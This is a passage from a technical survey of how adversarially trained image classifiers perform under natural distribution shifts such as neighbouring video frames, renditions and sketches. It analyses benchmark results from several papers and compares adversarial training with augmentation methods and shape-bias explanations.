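The first term depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to all the training data, and it adds nothing to the score of an input within $W_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Pretraining changes only the starting weights, so it can help with inputs unlike anything in the training set but not with inputs that could have come from it.

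Experiments on altered ImageNet pictures agreed with the theory. Pretraining gave substantial effective robustness when the test pictures were upside down or had a tint absent from training. It gave almost none when training pictures were tinted according to their label and test pictures had the same tints at random. Most ImageNetV2 photographs look like ImageNet photographs, so by this reasoning pretraining should help little with them.

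The theorem does not cover adversarial training, which changes the objective and not just the starting point. The loss of clean accuracy shows that adversarial training alters how a network treats familiar-looking photographs. But on photographs this similar to the ordinary test set, any gain or loss should appear in both accuracies, which keeps the model on the line.

### Neighbouring video frames

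Two video frames a fraction of a second apart usually look the same to a person, but a classifier may label one correctly and the other incorrectly. Of the natural shifts in the 2020 collection, this change between neighbouring frames is closest to what adversarial training prepares a network for, because in both cases the label should stay the same when the image changes slightly.

Taori and colleagues used two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust, with 1,109 clips in 30 broad classes, and YTBB-Robust, with 2,530 clips in 24. Each clip has one central picture, the anchor frame. People had checked which of the surrounding frames looked similar to it. The metric is called pm-k, for "plus or minus k frames":

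$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{pm}\text{-}k}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{x\in F_k(i)} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x)=y_i\big].$$

Here $F_k(i)$ contains the anchor frame of clip $i$ and the similar frames up to $k$ places before or after it. A clip counts as correct only if the classifier labels all of these frames correctly. With $k = 0$ the metric is ordinary accuracy on the anchor frames, and with $k = 10$ one mistake on any of up to 20 neighbours makes the whole clip count as wrong. Like adversarial evaluation, pm-10 measures worst-case performance over a neighbourhood, but all the candidates are real frames.

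To measure ρ, Taori and colleagues treated pm-0 as the ordinary accuracy and pm-10 as the shifted one. Robust models did much better here than on ImageNetV2:

| Points, except in the last row | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Average ρ, all Lp-robust models | +6.7 | +4.9 |
| Average ρ, robust ResNet-50s | +4.3 | +3.9 |
| Average τ, robust ResNet-50s | −8.5 | −0.7 |
| Correlation with ρ under attack, non-standard models | 0.84 | 0.70 |

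Since τ is measured against the standard ResNet-50, the two ResNet-50 rows are best read together. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the robust ResNet-50s are 4.3 points above the trend but 8.5 points below the standard ResNet-50. If the standard network lies on the trend, the robust networks' lower accuracy on the anchor frames would by itself put them about 12.8 points behind, and their greater consistency from frame to frame offsets about a third of that gap. On YTBB-Robust, the expected gap is only about 4.6 points, and consistency offsets nearly all of it. The standard network is therefore still the better choice for labelling the most clips correctly throughout on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, but the choice hardly matters on YTBB-Robust.

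This counts as robustness carrying over from computed changes to natural ones, because neighbouring frames usually differ by much more than the perturbation budget allows. If the camera moves by the width of one pixel, the values along a sharp edge can change by a hundred levels or more, while an L∞ budget of 4/255 allows a change of only four.

However, a classifier can score well on this metric by ignoring differences between images. A program that answered "dog" to every picture would have the same accuracy at pm-0 and pm-10, and so a positive ρ. Robust models are far from that extreme, but part of their advantage may come from responding less to all image details, including those that matter for the label.

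On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, steadiness correlates almost as strongly with resistance to JPEG compression (0.80) as with resistance to attack. Networks that resist one often resist the other, so the correlations do not show what produces the steadiness. Taori and colleagues warn against treating such correlations as causal.

Predictions can also become steadier without adversarial training. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which used 300 million extra images and learned partly from labels an earlier network had given them, has a ρ of +2.4 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +7.4 on YTBB-Robust. It gets 88.3% on ImageNet, the highest accuracy in the collection, so unlike the robust ResNet-50s, it doesn't trade accuracy for steadier predictions.

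The video frames also involve a more usual kind of shift, from ImageNet photographs to the anchor frames. On the YTBB-Robust anchors, the L2-robust ResNet-50 and an L∞-robust one each had a ρ of +6.4, far more than on ImageNetV2. But the baseline fits this shift poorly, so this figure is less reliable than those for neighbouring frames. Most of the robust models still had a negative τ.

### Whether resistance to attack survives the shift

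In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked pictures from shifted distributions to test whether 706 robust models would resist attacks on new pictures. Clean accuracy on ImageNetV2 does not measure this, because it is computed on unattacked pictures.

For CIFAR-10, the natural shifts include two newly collected test sets (CIFAR10.1 and CIFAR10.2), a set drawn from other sources (CINIC) and a set of renditions. For ImageNet, they are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Li and colleagues added 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five strengths each. They attacked all of these shifted images with the norm and budget that the models had trained against (L∞ 8/255 or L2 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and L∞ 4/255 on ImageNet). They also attacked the ordinary test images in six ways that the models had not trained against, including larger budgets, other norms, small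 spatial distortions and colour changes.

They summarise the result as an average loss of robustness of 18%, 31% and 24% in the three settings. These are percentage points, adversarial accuracy on ordinary pictures minus adversarial accuracy under the shift, and each averages two rather different tests:

| Setting | Loss on shifted pictures | Loss under new attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 18 | 18 | 18 |
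| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 | 42 | 31 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 27 | 22 | 24 |

The 31-point loss comes mostly from new attacks rather than new pictures. Reproduced test sets have little weight in any of the averages. The score on shifted pictures gives equal weight to natural shifts and corruptions, and ImageNetV2 is one of four natural shifts, so it contributes one sixteenth of the 24 points. The loss varies widely among the CIFAR-10 shifts and reaches 38 points on renditions, twice the average.

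Li and colleagues conclude that models with more robustness on ordinary pictures also lose more of it under a shift. That is true in points but not in proportion. Their CIFAR-10 results for three L∞-robust networks show the difference:

| Rank on ordinary pictures | Clean accuracy, ordinary → shifted | Adversarial accuracy, ordinary → shifted | Share of adversarial accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
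| 1 | 93.2% → 76.0% | 70.7% → 44.4% | 63% |
| 76 | 84.9% → 66.5% | 52.6% → 31.6% | 60% |
| 111 | 83.3% → 64.9% | 43.3% → 25.3% | 58% |

The top network loses 26 points and the bottom one 18, but the top network keeps a slightly larger share of its original score. Better robustness on ordinary pictures still goes with better robustness on shifted ones. Li and colleagues found the same across the whole collection, and the relationship is nearly linear for many of the shifts.

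Adversarial accuracy falls more than clean accuracy on the shifted pictures. The top network keeps 82% of its clean accuracy but only 63% of its adversarial accuracy. Part of the adversarial drop is unavoidable, because a picture the network already gets wrong also counts as an error under attack. But even among the pictures it gets right without an attack, the share it still gets right under attack falls from 76% to 58%. Many shifted pictures seem to lie closer to the boundary between two classes, so a permitted change is more likely to push them across it.

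Li and colleagues also extended the straight line to a hypothetical model that withstands every attack on ordinary pictures. They predicted that its accuracy under attack on the shifted pictures would be 66% for CIFAR-10 at L∞ and only 43% for ImageNet. The ImageNet prediction requires a long extrapolation, because the best robust models of 2023 kept only a little over 60% accuracy under attack on ordinary ImageNet pictures. It also averages over corruptions and deliberately difficult photographs, so such a model could do considerably better than 43% on ImageNetV2 alone.

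## Renditions and sketches

Adversarially robust models follow the standard trend on ImageNetV2 but score far above it on renditions such as paintings, toys and embroidery. Taori and colleagues found one adversarially trained network with an effective robustness ρ of 22.7 points and a relative robustness τ of 5.7 points on ImageNet-R. Both values are positive, so the network meets their two conditions for a useful method.

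The network was one of Facebook's feature-denoising models. At each position in the picture, a denoising layer adds a weighted average of the features at all positions to the original features. This smooths out the disturbance that an attack causes inside the network.

Denoising layers are probably not the main reason Facebook's three networks score far above the trend on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The three have similar scores, and although Taori and colleagues describe them all as feature-denoising models, their list labels one, a ResNet-152, as the baseline without those layers. The size of the perturbations used in training may matter more. According to Liu and colleagues, the ResNet-152 with denoising layers was trained against L∞ changes of up to 16/255, four times the usual limit.

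The 22.7 points are a record only among networks trained on ImageNet alone. Networks pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures reached up to 29.1, but people post many drawings and cartoons on Instagram, so ImageNet-R may hardly be a distribution shift for these networks. Hendrycks and colleagues found that Instagram pretraining raised a ResNeXt-101's accuracy on renditions from 42.5% to 75.8%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million pictures, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy only from 36.1% to 37.2%. The robust models learned only from slightly altered ImageNet photographs, yet did better on pictures that ImageNet's collection rules had mostly excluded.

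### The weak correlation across models

Taori and colleagues' main conclusion is that the robustness methods of 2020 offered "little to no improvement" on natural shifts. They based it on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and the video frames. They added ImageNet-R only after Hendrycks and colleagues had used it to dispute an earlier version of the paper, and they acknowledge the robust models' results on it as an exception. The conclusion fairly summarizes the shifts it was based on, but it is too broad to apply to natural shifts in general.

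The paper's correlations seem to be evidence against this. Across the non-standard models, ρ under attack and ρ on ImageNet-R correlate at only 0.30, so one accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. However, the comparison mixes adversarially robust models with networks that do well on renditions for unrelated reasons, such as Instagram pretraining.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that adversarial training always adds 15 points to ρ on renditions. A collection contains three adversarially trained models at +15, three networks trained with a method that has no effect at 0, and three Instagram networks at +25. Only the adversarially trained models resist attacks. The correlation between resisting attacks and ρ on renditions is then only 0.11, even though adversarial training raised ρ every time.

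Resistance to image corruptions such as blur and noise has a similarly weak correlation with ρ on ImageNet-R across all these models, at 0.35. The correlation rises to 0.76 among the networks whose robustness method was neither adversarial training nor extra data, so a low correlation in a mixed collection can hide a strong one within part of it. Comparing the same architecture with and without adversarial training is a better way to find out what the training does.

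### The same architecture trained both ways

The 2023 benchmark by Liu and colleagues allows this comparison for 11 of the architectures that they adversarially trained themselves. Six of them show the range of results, with the standard network's accuracy first and the robust one's second:

| Architecture | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | τ | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 → 66.1 | 35.4 → 40.3 | +4.9 | 23.0 → 21.8 | −1.2 |
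| ResNet-152 | 78.2 → 72.4 | 40.5 → 47.2 | +6.7 | 27.9 → 29.9 | +2.0 |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 81.5 → 70.1 | 44.2 → 42.0 | −2.2 | 32.5 → 23.8 | −8.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3 → 78.1 | 53.5 → 59.4 | +5.9 | 40.1 → 45.1 | +5.0 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 → 76.8 | 46.6 → 53.5 | +6.9 | 32.4 → 39.3 | +6.9 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 → 73.4 | 32.8 → 50.7 | +17.9 | 23.7 → 35.7 | +12.0 |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on ImageNet-R for all 11 architectures except Wide-ResNet-50. On ImageNet-Sketch, it helped eight and hurt ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and Wide-ResNet-50. Sampling error is about half a point on either test set, so it cannot explain most of these changes. Three robust XCiT transformers from another group gained less on ImageNet-R (0.7 to 2.8 points) and lost between 0 and 1.7 points on ImageNet-Sketch.

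Liu and colleagues generally judge adversarial training negatively, but they make an exception for changes of image style. They attribute this exception to adversarially trained models' greater reliance on shape.

The mixed signs of τ have a fairly simple explanation. Any benefit of adversarial training on renditions has to outweigh the loss that goes with lower clean accuracy. For a standard network $f$ and its robust version $f'$, the definitions of ρ and τ give

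$$\tau(f') = \rho(f') - \big[\mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f'))\big].$$

The term in brackets is this expected loss. The benchmark's 13 standard convolutional networks again supply β, with a separate line for each test set. None of the 13 lies more than 3.5 points from either line. For the four convolutional architectures in the table, the two parts are:

| Architecture | ImageNet-R: expected loss | ImageNet-R: ρ | ImageNet-Sketch: expected loss | ImageNet-Sketch: ρ |
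|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.2 | +18.1 | 10.0 | +8.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 10.5 | +17.2 | 9.0 | +11.0 |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 17.4 | +15.2 | 16.0 | +7.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 14.0 | +19.9 | 13.1 | +18.1 |

For example, a standard network with the same clean accuracy as the robust ResNet-50 should get about 22.2% on ImageNet-R, 13.2 points below the standard ResNet-50. The robust network gets 40.3%, which is 18.1 points more than expected and 4.9 points more than the standard ResNet-50.

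The figures for ImageNet-R are rough because the benchmark does not report ImageNet accuracy for the 200 classes alone, but they seem about right. The same calculation gives +22.1 for Facebook's ResNet-152 with denoising layers, close to the 22.7 that Taori and colleagues obtained for one of these models using the correct classes.

All 11 robust convolutional networks in the benchmark, including those from other groups, have a ρ between 15 and 22 points on ImageNet-R. The benefit of adversarial training on renditions therefore varies much less across networks than τ does, and whether a robust network beats the standard one depends largely on how much clean accuracy it loses. On ImageNet-Sketch, ρ is 16 to 18 points for the ConvNeXts but only 7 to 11 for the ResNets. This lower ρ is why adversarial training helps a ResNet-50 on renditions but not on sketches.

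An apparent counterexample fits the same pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained at L∞ 4/255 with a fast form of adversarial training that takes a single attack step. It scored 31.4% on ImageNet-R, down from 36.1% for the standard network. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software toolkit for robust vision models, lists a ResNet-50 trained this way with 55.6% clean accuracy, ten points below the one that Liu and colleagues trained. A standard model with that clean accuracy should get about 13% on ImageNet-R. If the listed network is the one that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, as seems likely, its ρ is about 18 points, as high as the other ResNet-50s', but not enough to make up for its loss of clean accuracy.

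The feature-denoising ResNet-152's results on the two collections are harder to reconcile. Taori and colleagues report that several robust models, including Facebook's, have a substantial τ on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. In the 2023 benchmark, the ResNet-152 with denoising layers scores 3.0 points higher than the standard ResNet-152 on renditions but 4.1 points lower on sketches. The same network has an unexplained low score on ImageNetV2 in that benchmark, so its results from the benchmark deserve less weight.

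### Could something else explain the gain?

In both pairs of networks with equal clean accuracy, the robust network scored about the same as the standard one on ImageNetV2 but does much better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The robust ConvNeXt-L gets 59.4% on ImageNet-R and 45.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, while the standard ResNet-152 gets 40.5% and 27.9%. The robust ConvNeXt-S beats the standard ResNet-50 by 18.3 and 16.4 points. The baseline includes many standard networks with clean accuracy similar to these pairs, so the large ρ is not just an artefact of extending the line to low accuracies.

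Each pair compares a modern architecture with an older one, but the modern design doesn't seem to explain the higher accuracy on renditions. Standard ConvNeXts, which should also lie above the trend if it did, score one to three points below lines fitted only to the ten older convolutional networks. The effect also appears within the ResNet family, where the robust ResNet-152 is 3.5 points less accurate than the standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet but 11.8 points more accurate on renditions and 6.9 on sketches.

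The robust ConvNeXts and Swin Transformers were trained on heavily augmented images, which were randomly transformed (RandAugment) or blended with one another (Mixup). The standard versions were trained with most of the same techniques. Since the standard ConvNeXts show no advantage on renditions, this augmentation is unlikely to explain the robust models' advantage.

For Wide-ResNet-50, as on ImageNetV2, τ depends heavily on the training recipe of the standard network used for comparison. A standard network with the clean accuracy of the copy in the 2020 collection should get about 40% on ImageNet-R and 28% on ImageNet-Sketch. Compared with that network, adversarial training gains about 2 points on renditions and loses about 4 on sketches, instead of losing 2.2 and 8.7. The one negative result on ImageNet-R may therefore come from an unusually well-trained standard network.

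ViT-B's 17.9-point gain on ImageNet-R is the largest in the table for a model of its size, but also the least convincing, because the baseline is weak. The standard ViT-B gets only 75.8% on ImageNet, while other standard transformers of similar size get over 82%. Vision transformers have less built-in structure suited to images than convolutional networks, so they have to learn more from data. Liu and colleagues suspect that adversarial examples partly make up for this by acting as data augmentation.

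The same benchmark includes a better ViT-B for comparison, pretrained with MAE (masked autoencoding), in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture without labels. This ViT-B gets 49.8% on ImageNet-R and 36.4% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 50.7% and 35.7% for the adversarially trained one. Measured against the MAE network, the gain from adversarial training on ImageNet-R shrinks from 17.9 points to 0.9, and the gain on ImageNet-Sketch becomes a loss of 0.7 points. The MAE network is also more accurate on ImageNet, at 83.6% compared with 73.4%.

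A weak baseline inflates τ but has little effect on ρ. The robust ViT-B is 19 points above the trend for convolutional networks on renditions and 16 points above it on sketches, while the standard ViT-B is within 3 points of the trend on both. The robust ViT-B is unusually good at renditions for its clean accuracy, but better standard training would raise a ViT-B's score on renditions about as much as adversarial training does.

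Some robust networks start from ImageNet-21K weights, and Liu and colleagues recommend this because it speeds up adversarial training. However, their robust Swin-B and ViT-B appear to have started from random weights. In one experiment, they trained both architectures with and without pretraining. The networks in their main results have exactly the same clean accuracy as the versions without pretraining, and the same accuracy under two of the attacks.

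The experiment did not include ConvNeXt, but pretraining would not be enough to explain its results. Ordinary ImageNet-21K pretraining raises the standard ConvNeXt-L from 53.5% to 64.2% on renditions and from 40.1% to 49.9% on sketches. Most of this increase is in line with the rise in clean accuracy, and ρ is less than 5 points on ImageNet-R and about 2 on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 20 and 18 for the robust ConvNeXt-L.

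### AdvProp

If adversarial examples teach a network something useful about renditions, it would be good to keep that benefit without the loss of clean accuracy. AdvProp (adversarial propagation) tries to do this by training on ordinary and adversarial pictures together. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, minimise the sum of the two losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

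Earlier attempts to mix the two kinds of pictures had usually lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues blamed batch normalization, a layer that rescales a network's features using their mean and variance over the current batch of pictures. Adversarial pictures produce features with a different distribution, so a mixed batch gives a mean and variance that suit neither kind. AdvProp therefore has two sets of these layers and shares all the other weights:

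1. The network attacks a batch of ordinary pictures, using the auxiliary normalization layers, to make an adversarial copy of each picture.
2. The ordinary pictures pass through the network with the main normalization layers, and the adversarial copies pass through it with the auxiliary ones.
3. One update lowers the sum of the two losses.
4. After training, the auxiliary layers go, and the network classifies new pictures with the main ones.

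AdvProp's extra layers add only 0.5% to EfficientNet-B7's parameter count. AdvProp raised the model's clean accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%, and its accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of validation images repainted by a style-transfer program, by 4.8 points to 26.6%.

A simpler experiment in the same paper supports the idea that ordinary and adversarial pictures conflict in training. An EfficientNet-B3 trained only on adversarial pictures got 78.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.7% with standard training. When the last part of training used ordinary pictures, the network recovered 3.3 of the 3.5 points it had lost. Xie and colleagues preferred to train on both kinds throughout because finishing on ordinary pictures might overwrite some of what the network had learned from the adversarial ones.

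Taori and colleagues found that an EfficientNet trained with AdvProp got 57.8% on ImageNet-R, the highest of any network in their collection trained without extra data. Its ρ was 7.5 points, a third of the feature-denoising model's. Much of the 57.8% therefore comes from the general accuracy of EfficientNets, and AdvProp has a smaller effect than full adversarial training, but with less of a downside.

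Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, ran a better-controlled test, using one architecture, ResNet-50, and the same basic recipe throughout. They also measured how much of the benefit depends on compute. AdvProp with a $K$-step attack takes $K+2$ times as much compute as standard training, because it needs $K$ passes to make the adversarial images, one to train on them and one to train on the ordinary images.

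| Training of ResNet-50 | Cost | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1× | 76.2% | 36.3% |
| AdvProp, 5 attack steps | 7× | 77.0% | 42.3% |
| AdvProp, 1 attack step | 3× | 77.5% | 39.5% |
| AdvProp, 5 attack steps, 15 epochs | 1× | 66.8% | 31.7% |
| AdvProp, 1 attack step, 35 epochs | 1× | 73.9% | 36.5% |
| Fast AdvProp | 1× | 76.5% | 38.2% |

With enough computation, AdvProp improves accuracy on renditions by 6 points and clean accuracy by 0.8. The stronger attack helps more on renditions, but the weaker one gives slightly higher clean accuracy. When Mei and colleagues cut the number of epochs (passes through the training data) to match the computation used in standard training, most or all of the benefit disappeared. They did not include a standard network trained for seven times as long, so the extra computation may account for part of the 6 points.

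Fast AdvProp saves computation by attacking only about a fifth of the pictures, with one step each, and by also using the attack's gradients to update the weights. It keeps about a third of the gain on renditions with no extra computation.

The full gain has been hard to reproduce. Mao and colleagues tested an existing ResNet-50 trained with AdvProp, which got 40.1% on ImageNet-R and 26.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. When they trained one themselves, it reached only 37.4% and 24.7%, barely above a standard ResNet-50.

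### Discrete and pyramid adversarial training

The changes that an Lp budget allows have little in common with the difference between a photograph and a cartoon. Two later methods for vision transformers change what the attack can do.

Discrete adversarial training (DAT) represents an image as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary of visual patterns and looks for damaging changes to that sequence. These changes can replace one local pattern with another, which may change many pixels by a large amount. In tests by Mao and colleagues, a ViT-B trained with DAT gets 81.4% on ImageNet, 49.6% on ImageNet-R and 36.5% on ImageNet-Sketch.

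The DAT network scores within about a point of the 2023 benchmark's adversarially trained ViT-B on both renditions and sketches, and is 8 points more accurate on ordinary photographs. It is therefore the more useful classifier unless someone needs the robust ViT-B's level of resistance to Lp attacks.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the adversarial part of DAT. T2T-14, a smaller standard transformer with nearly the same clean accuracy (81.6%), gets 44.7% on ImageNet-R and 32.2% on ImageNet-Sketch, so DAT seems to add 4 or 5 points. But RVT-S, a transformer designed for robustness and trained without adversarial examples, gets 47.8% and 35.3% in the toolkit. The MAE-pretrained ViT-B does about as well as the DAT network on both test sets.

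Pyramid adversarial training keeps the attack in pixel space but lets it act at several scales. Besides adding fine noise, the attack can brighten or darken whole regions of a picture, with a separate limit for each scale. The purpose, as with DAT, is to cover a wider range of changes that leave the object recognisable. Mao and colleagues mention pyramid training among methods for improving accuracy on shifted pictures, but their benchmark does not include it.

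### Augmentation without an attack

Besides adversarial examples, some random alterations to training pictures also help with renditions. AugMix applies random chains of simple operations, such as shifting the picture or reducing its number of colour levels, and mixes the results. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced a more drastic method, DeepAugment. It randomly damages a network that normally compresses images or increases their resolution, for instance by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs, then passes each picture through it. The output still shows the same object, but with strange colours and textures. The classifier then trains on the distorted pictures alongside the originals.

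Their results for ResNet-50, given here as accuracies, compare these methods with the fast adversarial training discussed above:

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| Fast adversarial training, L∞ 4/255 | 74.9% | 31.4% |
| Random speckle noise | 91.9% | 37.9% |
| AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% |
| Style transfer | 91.1% | 41.5% |
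| DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% |

DeepAugment beats AugMix by only 1.1 points. When Mao and colleagues retrained both in 2025, AugMix was slightly ahead, with 43.3% against 42.8% on ImageNet-R and 29.8% against 29.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, so neither method is clearly better alone. Combining them adds more than 4 points to either one, probably because AugMix makes simple geometric and tonal changes to images while DeepAugment mainly disrupts their texture.

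Taori and colleagues give DeepAugment with AugMix a ρ of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R with ResNet-50 and 11.2 with the larger ResNeXt-101. These values are about half the ρ of the feature-denoising model, but the combination loses almost no clean accuracy. The ResNet-50 trained with it labels 46.8% of the renditions correctly, compared with 40.3% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 of the 2023 benchmark. Adversarial training ranks first by ρ, but the random augmentations rank first by accuracy on renditions, which is the measure that matters for anyone who needs to label renditions with a ResNet-50.

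On sketches, random augmentation beats adversarial training even more clearly for the ResNet-50. Several methods in the 2025 toolkit reach about 30% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, and training on both ordinary and style-transferred pictures reaches 31.4%. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 gets 21.8%, slightly less than the standard one.

Adversarial training compares better with larger networks. Among networks in the 2023 benchmark trained only on ImageNet and without a separate pretraining stage, the robust ConvNeXt-L has the highest accuracy on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The closest competitor with such a stage, a ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet with MAE, scores about a point higher on each, with 60.0% on renditions and 46.4% on sketches. Its clean accuracy is 85.1%, compared with 78.1% for the robust ConvNeXt-L.

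The robust networks released with the 2025 toolkit do not change this comparison. Mao and colleagues report these networks' accuracy only on ordinary pictures and under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The best of them, a Swin-B, has 47.4% accuracy under attacks of size 4/255. The Swin-B that Liu and colleagues trained in 2023 has 57.3%, but the two groups tested on different samples of pictures. The toolkit's highest scores on renditions come from a ViT-B that was pretrained on captioned web pictures and not adversarially trained, which reaches 79.1% on ImageNet-R and 53.6% on ImageNet-Sketch.

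## Shape, texture and spatial frequency as explanations

The usual explanation for robust models' high scores on renditions and sketches has three steps. First, adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail, which small perturbations corrupt most easily. Second, the network then has to rely on outlines and coarse structure. Third, drawings and toys keep an object's outline but lose its natural texture, so the network should recognise more of them. The first two steps have good experimental support, but the evidence that these changes cause the gain on drawings is mostly correlational.

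### Fine detail and low-pass filtering

A picture can be split into waves of different spatial frequencies. Low-frequency waves, which rise and fall only a few times across the picture, make up the broad areas of light and dark. High-frequency waves supply sharp edges and the texture of fur and woven cloth. A low-pass filter blurs the picture by removing all waves above a cutoff frequency, and raising the cutoff brings detail back.

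Liu and colleagues used such a filter to measure what they call frequency bias. For each picture, they looked for the lowest cutoff $f_c$ at which the network still gave the correct class, and then averaged over the $N'$ pictures that it classified correctly without a filter:

$$f_{\mathrm{bias}} = \frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i=1}^{N'} \min f_c(x_i).$$

A low value means that coarse structure is enough for the network. Adversarial training lowered the value for all 14 architectures they compared, including these six:

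| Architecture | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.1 | 22.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 30.0 | 24.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.7 | 21.9 |
| ViT-B | 28.5 | 21.3 |
| Swin-B | 28.1 | 21.6 |
| XCiT-L | 28.6 | 25.7 |

One weakness of the measure is that $N'$ covers different pictures for each network. A robust network classifies fewer pictures correctly, and those may be the ones that are easy to recognise even when blurred.

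Given the results in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024), this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The paper tests ResNet-50s that differ only in the perturbation budget used in training. Its low-frequency score is a network's average accuracy on images filtered at four cutoffs, divided by its accuracy on unfiltered images. The score was 0.62 with ordinary training (a budget of zero) and 0.67 with a tiny L2 budget of 0.03. These two networks have almost the same clean accuracy (75.8%), so the shift towards coarse structure begins before accuracy drops noticeably. At the usual L2 budget of 3, the score was 0.76.

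Smoother convolutional filters may also help explain why some robust networks rely less on fine detail. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, measured how much neighbouring weights differ within a network's filters. Filters with smaller differences are smoother and let less pixel-level noise through. Adversarial training reduced the average difference from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet, two older convolutional networks, but raised it slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.4 to 20.0. Robust ResNet-50s still rely on coarse structure as much as other robust networks do, so smooth filters can't be the only way to block fine detail.

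### Shape against texture

Whether a network uses shape needs to be tested separately from whether it relies on low frequencies. Liu and colleagues infer from their filtering results that robust networks are more shape-biased, reasoning that low-frequency information usually contains objects' shapes. But a blurred picture also keeps colours and backgrounds, and a sharp outline needs high frequencies.

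The standard one is the cue-conflict test, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its pictures combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's silhouette covered in elephant skin. A network that answers "cat" has followed the shape, and one that answers "elephant" has followed the texture. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the two:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

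People have a shape bias of about 0.96. Chen and colleagues tested three architectures on 1,200 of these pictures, grouping ImageNet's classes into the test's 16 broad categories. Adversarial training with an L2 budget of 3 raised shape bias from 0.26 to 0.65 in AlexNet, from 0.25 to 0.66 in GoogLeNet and from 0.22 to 0.70 in ResNet-50. Two ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp scored 0.32 and 0.37, which fits AdvProp's smaller advantage on renditions.

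These scores ignore answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, which made up between 27% and 44% of all answers, depending on the network. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) object that the test covers only 16 categories, that its designers picked the textures by hand, and that the pictures contain far more texture than ordinary photographs do.

Hoak and colleagues propose a measure for real photographs instead. They record which classes a network assigns to pictures of pure texture, then label each photograph with the texture that produces the most similar output from the network. By this method, over 90% of the photographs in ImageNet-A, a set chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, contain a texture atypical of their true class. Part of that result is built into the method, because a photograph that the network mistakes for a honeycomb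 will tend to receive a texture that the network associates with honeycombs. The labels do have some basis in the pictures, since people in the study who chose among four textures picked the one the method had assigned 61% of the time, against 25% by chance.

A less artificial way to test for shape is to remove one kind of information and see how much accuracy is left. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this with ResNet-18s trained on two smaller collections, Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet. In one experiment, they used style transfer to replace the textures of the test pictures. They also included an undertrained standard network, whose clean accuracy was about as low as the robust networks'. The accuracies on restyled pictures below count only pictures that the network had classified correctly in their original form:

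| Training of ResNet-18 | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, restyled | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 16.8% | 72.0% | 7.3% |
| Standard, undertrained | 69.0% | 9.8% | 60.4% | 7.2% |
| Robust, largest L∞ budget | 66.4% | 19.8% | 54.4% | 18.8% |
| Robust, smallest L2 budget | 74.1% | 22.5% | 64.2% | 21.1% |

Every robust network beat the standard one on restyled pictures, by 3 to 6 points on Caltech-256 and by 8 to 14 on Tiny ImageNet. The undertrained network did no better than the standard one, so low clean accuracy does not by itself make a network less dependent on texture.

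Zhang and Zhu also pushed each colour value $v$, on a scale from 0 to 1, towards one of the two extremes:

$$v' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p} + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At $p = 2$ the image is unchanged. At $p = 8$, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and at $p = 1024$ it becomes 0.998. This removes surface texture but keeps contours. The robust networks lost much less accuracy on these images than the standard ones, and the more a network resisted attacks, the less accuracy it lost.

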